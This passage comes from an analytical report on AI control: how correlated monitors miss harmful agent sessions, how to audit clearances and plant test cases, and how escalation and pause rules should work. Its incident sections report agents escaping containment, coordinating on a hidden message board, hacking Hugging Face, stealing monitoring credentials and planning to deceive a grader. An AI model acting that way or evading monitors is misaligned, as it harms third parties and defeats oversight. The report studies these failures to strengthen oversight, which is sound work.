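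If monitors' misses were as correlated as these judges' errors, two monitors that each missed 10% of harmful sessions would both miss the same 4.5% of those sessions, which is close to the figure in the invented example. Buying the second monitor from another company might not help much. Kohli found that errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families.

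A company could instead choose models by how different their writing is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers that share more patterns shrink more. When the same models were tested on unrelated questions, the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

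A monitor may also disagree with a good one simply because it is less accurate. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 monitors on code with hidden backdoors. Better monitors agreed more, largely because they found the same real backdoors. Pairing a monitor with one from a different model family brought no detectable gain, and none of the panels Jha selected beat the best single monitor on new attacks.

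*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* had found that diverse panels of monitors, all built from GPT-4.1-mini, beat individual monitors. Much of the disagreement with Jha comes from which individual monitor a panel is compared with. Jha compares each panel with its own best member, but reproduces the earlier gain when comparing a panel with an ordinary monitor. Jha's panels also averaged their members' scores, so a weak member's low score could offset a strong member's alarm.

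Giving monitors different things to read may help more than choosing different models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested 12 small monitors that decided whether an agent's payment should go through. Each read one of three records: the invoice, the company's vendor file or the supplier's web page. The monitors that reliably approved a fraud had all read the same falsified record, whichever model they ran on. Requiring approval from monitors that had read at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted votes let through equally little fraud but blocked 7.4% of correct payments. For a coding agent, one monitor could read the agent's commands while another compared the server before and after the session.

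### Checking what the monitors cleared

Comparing monitors can't reveal a harmful session that all of them missed, so the company also has to check a sample of clearances.

Purely random checks find few misses. Even if reviewers recognise every miss they see, checking 1,000 of the 94,915 clearances in the running example has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the 10 misses. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 24,600 checks. Random checks might also deter a strategic monitor, like the outside auditor in the economic models, but a 1% chance that anyone checks a given clearance is a weak deterrent.

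Reviewers can do better by focusing their checks on the sessions where a miss would matter most. Suppose the agent could have deleted customer data in 5,000 of the cleared sessions, and that these contain four of the 10 misses. If reviewers spend 800 checks on this group and 200 on a random sample of the rest, their chance of finding at least one miss rises from 10% to about 51%. Any miss they find will probably also be serious.

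The company needs a measure of the stakes that a protective monitor can't distort, such as the agent's permissions. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes severity scores based on factors such as how much damage leaked credentials could do and whether a deletion can be undone. The scores are calibrated so that the same score means comparable harm across different kinds of failure.

The 200 random checks are still necessary, because harm could otherwise move to sessions that nobody checks. They also let the company estimate the total number of misses, if it weights each miss to reflect the share of sessions checked in its group. Reviewers checked about one in six high-stakes sessions, so a miss found there counts as about six, while a miss found in the rest counts as about 450.

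An automated check can be worth running on every clearance. The second check in the earlier cost example costs a hundredth as much as a needless stop and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. Running it on every clearance would cost about as much as 1,900 needless stops, including the stops it causes. If a miss costs as much as 500 needless stops, the check is worthwhile as long as it catches at least four of the 10 misses. It may catch fewer if it shares the monitor's blind spots.

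### Planting harmful sessions

A company can also plant harmful sessions among the real ones and count how many the monitor flags. Airports test baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of the planted threats. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few.

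Measuring a monitor's miss rate with planted cases takes far less work than searching for real misses. If a monitor clears 10 of 100 planted sessions, its miss rate on sessions like those is probably between 5% and 18%. Planted cases can also keep reviewers alert, because real misses are rare among clearances and screeners are more likely to overlook threats when threats are rare.

Frequent testing also helps. If a software update breaks a monitor, the fault will last on average for half the interval between tests, so planting a few test cases every day is safer than planting hundreds once a year.

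But the planted cases have to look real. Professional screeners judged that 34% of the airport images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide it. If a monitor misses 30% of real harmful sessions but identifies a third of the planted ones as tests and flags all of those, its measured miss rate would be only 20%. Planted cases also can't replace random checks, because they cover only the kinds of harm someone thought to plant.

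### Does the least reliable monitor get a veto?

If any monitor can stop a session, the least reliable one can needlessly halt much of the company's work. Suppose the company pairs its usual monitor with a poor one that catches 60% of harmful sessions and flags 35% of harmless ones. Under the either-of-two rule, misses fall from 10% to 4%, but the company needlessly stops about 38,200 sessions. The total cost is about 40,200, four times as much as with the usual monitor alone.

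Zanolini's experiments show that this can happen with real models. When any one monitor could block a payment, the small monitors blocked 98.5% of correct payments in a pilot test that included attempts to trick them into blocking. A group of frontier models blocked 31%.

By reviewing sessions in stages, the company can keep the second monitor without giving it a veto. One alarm triggers a closer look, but the company stops a session only if both monitors raise an alarm or the closer look confirms a single alarm. Suppose the closer look is the same check as before, which catches 90% of harmful sessions.

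With two good, independent monitors, about 330 sessions get two alarms. The company stops all of these immediately, though only about a quarter are harmful. Another 9,500 sessions get one alarm and go to the check. The total cost is about 1,840, slightly less than for two-out-of-three voting, because the check acts as a third monitor that runs only when the first two disagree.

Staged review also makes the poor monitor useful. Pairing it with the good monitor now costs about 6,600 in total, compared with 9,995 for the good monitor alone. This depends on the check being automated, since about 36,500 sessions would need checking, and on the check's errors being independent of the monitors' errors.

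If the company can't do that many checks, it should consider which monitor raised the alarm. A session that only the good monitor flags has a 1.1% chance of being harmful, compared with about 0.02% for one that only the poor monitor flags. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* uses likelihood ratios in this way to decide when to intervene, and also searches for the best choice of monitors to run. In a test on code review, its method caught more than twice as much harmful output as a simple baseline on the same budget.

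Staged review can leave clearances unchecked, though. The conference talk *Hierarchical Monitoring* describes a design in which a cheap monitor reads every session first. Sessions with high scores go straight to an audit, and those with middling scores go to a second, better monitor, but a low score ends the review. Harmful sessions that the cheap monitor scores as clearly safe, which are its worst misses, therefore never reach the better monitor. Sending the better monitor a random sample of the low-scoring sessions would show how often this happens.

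## What should happen after an alarm, and who must prove what?

When an alarm remains after the automated checks, people have to decide what to do while the agent may still be running. They have little time and may not know whether they are allowed to stop a colleague's experiment. An escalation policy settles in advance what to do and who has the authority to do it.

### The parts of an escalation policy

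A policy has to sort alarms by severity, because a company can't call in three teams for every odd command. For each level, it has to specify who receives the alarm, how long they have to respond and who may stop the activity. It also needs a standard of proof for dismissing the alarm, a default action and a record of what people decided and why.

OpenAI's August 2026 rule covers most of this for its own research. The table shows how the rule applies to the most severe alarms, with some details from the technical report OpenAI published that month on the Hugging Face incident.

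| Part of the policy | OpenAI's rule for the most severe alarms |
|---|---|
| **Severity** | The monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| **Who receives the alarm** | The safety, security and research teams, at any hour |
| **Time limit** | 30 minutes |
| **Who may stop the activity** | The staff who receive the page |
| **Standard for dismissing it** | The teams determine conclusively that the alarm is false |
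| **Default action** | The teams pause the activity |
| **Record** | The published rule doesn't mention one |

OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging the activity. An agent could therefore run for about an hour between the flag and the pause.

For less severe alarms, OpenAI was still working out in August which behaviours need escalation and how staff should respond to each. For training runs, it planned three levels of response: containing the problem immediately, correcting it during the run, or correcting it before the next run.

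OpenAI followed in September with a process for publishing incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. But a list of confirmed incidents leaves out dismissed alarms, which a company needs to record to find out whether its staff dismiss too many.

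### What "likely" and "conclusively" require

The 30-minute rule treats alarms and clearances differently in three of the five senses from the start of this report. It requires strong proof to dismiss an alarm, and it makes a pause the default. Alarms also get more checking, since the more expensive automated investigators examine only what cheaper detectors have flagged. The rule doesn't involve rewarding the monitor, and its threshold doesn't obviously favour alarms, because the system has to find a violation "likely" before it pages all three teams.

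The words "likely" and "conclusively" imply very different weights for the two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Suppose "likely" means a probability above 50%, and an alarm is "conclusively" false once the probability of a violation falls below 1%. By the cost formula, the first threshold is right if the two errors are equally bad, and the second is right if a miss is 99 times worse.

If the monitoring system estimates a 30% chance of a violation, nobody gets a top-level page. If it estimates 60% and the teams' investigation lowers that to 30%, they should pause, even though the evidence is no stronger than in the first case. This is partly reasonable because paging three teams takes more staff time than an ordinary alert, and a lower-level response might deal with the 30% case. But the strict standard only protects against harm that the monitor has already rated as likely.

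The standard also concerns whether the alarm is false, which is different from whether the behaviour is acceptable. If staff confirm that an agent crossed a boundary but think it did no harm, the rule, read literally, still calls for a pause because the alarm was true.

OpenAI has applied a similar burden of proof to a whole model. It tightened security around Astra, an unreleased model, because early tests meant the company "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability, the highest category in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers of the most capable models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to justify continuing even if no monitor had raised an alarm. OpenAI describes full safety cases,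 like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

### Should the company pause first or investigate first?

Investigating an alarm for half an hour before pausing the run avoids interrupting work over a false alarm that someone can quickly explain, but it also lets a harmful run continue for that half hour.

Suppose that 98 of every 100 alarms are false, as in the 100,000-session example, and that all investigations take equally long. Pausing first loses an extra half hour of harmless work for each of the 98 false alarms and stops the two harmful runs half an hour sooner. Pausing first is therefore better if another half hour of a harmful run does more damage than 49 half-hour pauses of harmless work. An agent that is cheating on a programming test probably doesn't do that much damage, but an agent that has escaped onto the internet easily could.

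OpenAI now pauses first when monitoring detects a research model on the internet. The system pages security staff and stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI's document describes its safeguards from training to release.

Automatic stops can fail, though. On September 20, 2026, an agent in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a top-level alarm, the 30-minute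 rule required a pause about two hours earlier.

A company's written policy can thus make pausing the default while its systems carry on unless someone intervenes. OpenAI has tried to fix this. In August, it was developing a way to end an evaluation if paged staff didn't respond. By November, it had a central system called the Control Room, which stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 explains that the Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If the Control Room becomes unavailable, the model's output stops too.

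The September monitor took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert, and people then took hours to stop the run, so the 35-second speed matters less than it might seem. Stopping the model when the Control Room fails is probably the more useful change, because a broken safeguard then pauses the model automatically.

### What do monitoring and pausing cost?

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to produce output, though this varies a lot between workloads. If agents used 1,000 hours of computer time, monitoring them would take about another 200. Monitoring uses this compute whether or not an alarm goes off.

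Nobody outside OpenAI can use the 20% figure to calculate how much compute its monitoring uses in total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say what share of its compute it monitors. The August requirement covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, plus all use of Astra with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all inference by its most capable models in research.

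Long pauses add to the lost time. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in the summer of 2026, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. When it announced this in August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 to investigate the chatbot incident. Any work stopped by both pauses lost about 25 days, or 7% of a year.

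Pausing a single run after an alarm is far less disruptive than the two-week pause. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so if each false alarm took two hours to resolve, a run could stop for 168 false alarms before it lost as much time. The company's other runs would also continue during each short pause. If short pauses prevented even one long pause, the company could have many false alarms and still save time.

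A company can also limit the harm from a pause by choosing what to restart first. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one by one and prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to more secure environments. That order makes sense if stopping safety and alignment work does the most harm.

### How do other developers' rules compare?

Much of what developers publish concerns whole models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a model gains dangerous abilities before the developer has adequate protections, along with plans for internal and external oversight. These commitments apply to an evaluator's verdict, which a company can discuss for days. They don't cover how an engineer should respond to a monitor's alarm when there is no time for discussion.

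Anthropic's rules for Claude Code are closer to the 30-minute rule, since a session with too many blocks goes to the user, or ends if there is no user. Both companies therefore stop the activity when nobody is available to judge an alarm, but they differ in who can dismiss one. In Claude Code, the user can. OpenAI also lets users dismiss alarms in its long-running sessions, and they don't have to prove to anyone else that the monitor was wrong.

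Leaving the decision to the user is reasonable if the agent can damage only that user's project. It is harder to defend if the agent can reach other people's systems, as has happened at more than one company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

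In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several warnings before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to |
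| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
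| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach |

The alert on June 27 was correct. Responders investigated, found that agents were using an internal service in ways nobody had intended, and judged that the test could continue. The discovery may have seemed less serious because a hacking test is meant to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. Under the August rule, responders could have continued the test only by showing that the alarm was false, which it wasn't. But the rule would have applied only if the alert had counted as a likely violation of a critical boundary, and a first alert about unusual network activity might not have.

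Pausing on June 27 might not have prevented the breach. Responders acted decisively on July 5, taking the service offline, cancelling the agents' credentials and repairing the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed two days later, and on July 8 agents reached the internet through a different weakness.

A company's conditions for restarting matter as much as its conditions for stopping. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The messages might have received more attention if OpenAI had required an explanation of everything the agents had been doing, as well as repairs. OpenAI set stricter conditions after the September incident. TechSpot reports that the company planned to validate its fixes and run more simulated attacks before resuming work, and that it decided not to resume training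 the model involved.

The July 19 alert is the best argument for a short deadline. The security tool raised it at 12:03 UTC. At about 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the secrets. But the alert concerned unusual account activity, and staff connected it to the hacking test only later, so they might not have known what to pause within those 30 minutes.

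### Would the new rule have been bearable at the time?

Whether staff should have stopped the test on June 27 depends on how often the security tool raised similar alerts. The timeline in OpenAI's report covers events connected with the breach, so it can't show how many similar alerts came to nothing. If the tool raised an alert like this once a year, staff should clearly have paused the test. But if it raised 20 a day, pausing for each one might have made hacking tests impossible, and staff would have had some reason to treat this alert like the others.

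Under the cost formula, pausing at every alert is harder to justify when alerts are frequent. If a breach is 500 times as bad as a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile as long as at least one alert in about 500 comes before a breach that the pause would prevent. That is about one preventable breach every ten years if there is one alert a week, or one every 25 days if there are 20 alerts a day. If a pause prevents only half of the breaches that would otherwise follow, as the events after July 5 make plausible, breaches would have to be twice as frequent to justify the same number of pauses.

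Top-level alarms seem to be rare in ordinary work, since OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents had raised none in tens of millions of sessions by March 2026. A hacking test without the usual safeguards probably produces far more. Many alarms can have the same cause, however, so the relevant number is how many separate pauses they would require. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board. Even if each agent had set off its own alarm, one pause of the test could have dealt with them all.

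OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests, but it says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's automated grader. But OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so catching the same incident is a fairly easy test. The claim also doesn't show how often the system would have paged staff about harmless hacking tests. And a page doesn't stop anything by itself; staff had already received alerts on June 27 and July 5.

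OpenAI could check this by running the current monitor on all its research activity from May to July 2026, including harmless tests. It could then give the top-level alarms, with dates removed, to responders who hadn't worked on the incident, and allow them 30 minutes for each. If they chose to pause five harmless tests and the one that led to the breach, the rule would have been easy to follow. If they chose to pause 500 harmless tests, OpenAI would have needed a more accurate monitor before it could follow the rule.

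### Who should be able to dismiss an alarm?

The researchers who run an experiment usually know best what its agents are meant to do, so they can recognise many false alarms quickly. But they also lose the most from a pause. A team that counted only its own share of the harm from a breach, say 10 units out of 500, would set its threshold for pausing too high, at about 9% instead of 0.2%. Even an honest team may accept a weak explanation for an alarm that it hopes is false.

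A security team may have the opposite bias. It gets much of the blame for a breach and loses little when someone else's experiment stops. If it bore the full loss of 500 from a breach but only 0.1 from a needless pause, it would pause at a probability of 0.02%, a tenth of the right threshold.

OpenAI pages both teams, along with its safety team, but its published rule doesn't say what happens if they disagree. The research team's bias is likely to prevail if any one team can dismiss an alarm, and the security team's if all three have to agree to dismiss it. The company faces the same trade-off when it combines several monitors.

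A reasonable compromise would let any of the teams order a pause, since it is usually easy to undo, and require someone outside the research team to approve dismissing an alarm. The researchers would still explain what the agents were doing, but they would have to cite evidence that others could check, such as the instruction that prompted an agent's action. Like the biased advisers, the researchers are most believable when they agree that an alarm is real.

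When a person dismisses an alarm, they are in effect giving a clearance, so the company should audit dismissals too. This is much less work than auditing a monitor's clearances. If staff dismiss 50 top-level alarms in a month, an independent reviewer can read all of them.

Company leaders also have a stake in carrying on. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that this committee can request delays to a model's release, but its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change one. The committee may still restrain the company in private, but outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

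Disputes over disclosure also stay within the company. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree. Fried and Sabin report that employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Such an appeal helps more when a middle manager is hiding a problem than when senior leaders would prefer not to publish.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't show that a conflict of interest caused the mistake on June 27. OpenAI attributes the advice to continue to on-call response staff and doesn't mention pressure from the researchers. Staff may instead have lacked information, since another team had seen the message board in May and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand its significance. If so, better sharing of earlier alarms might have helped more than adding an approver.

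The outside review couldn't settle this because it didn't cover the June 27 decision to continue or the July 5 response. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. To judge how a company handles alarms, those researchers would also need the staff's messages from the day of the decision and a list of similar alerts the same staff had dismissed in the weeks before.
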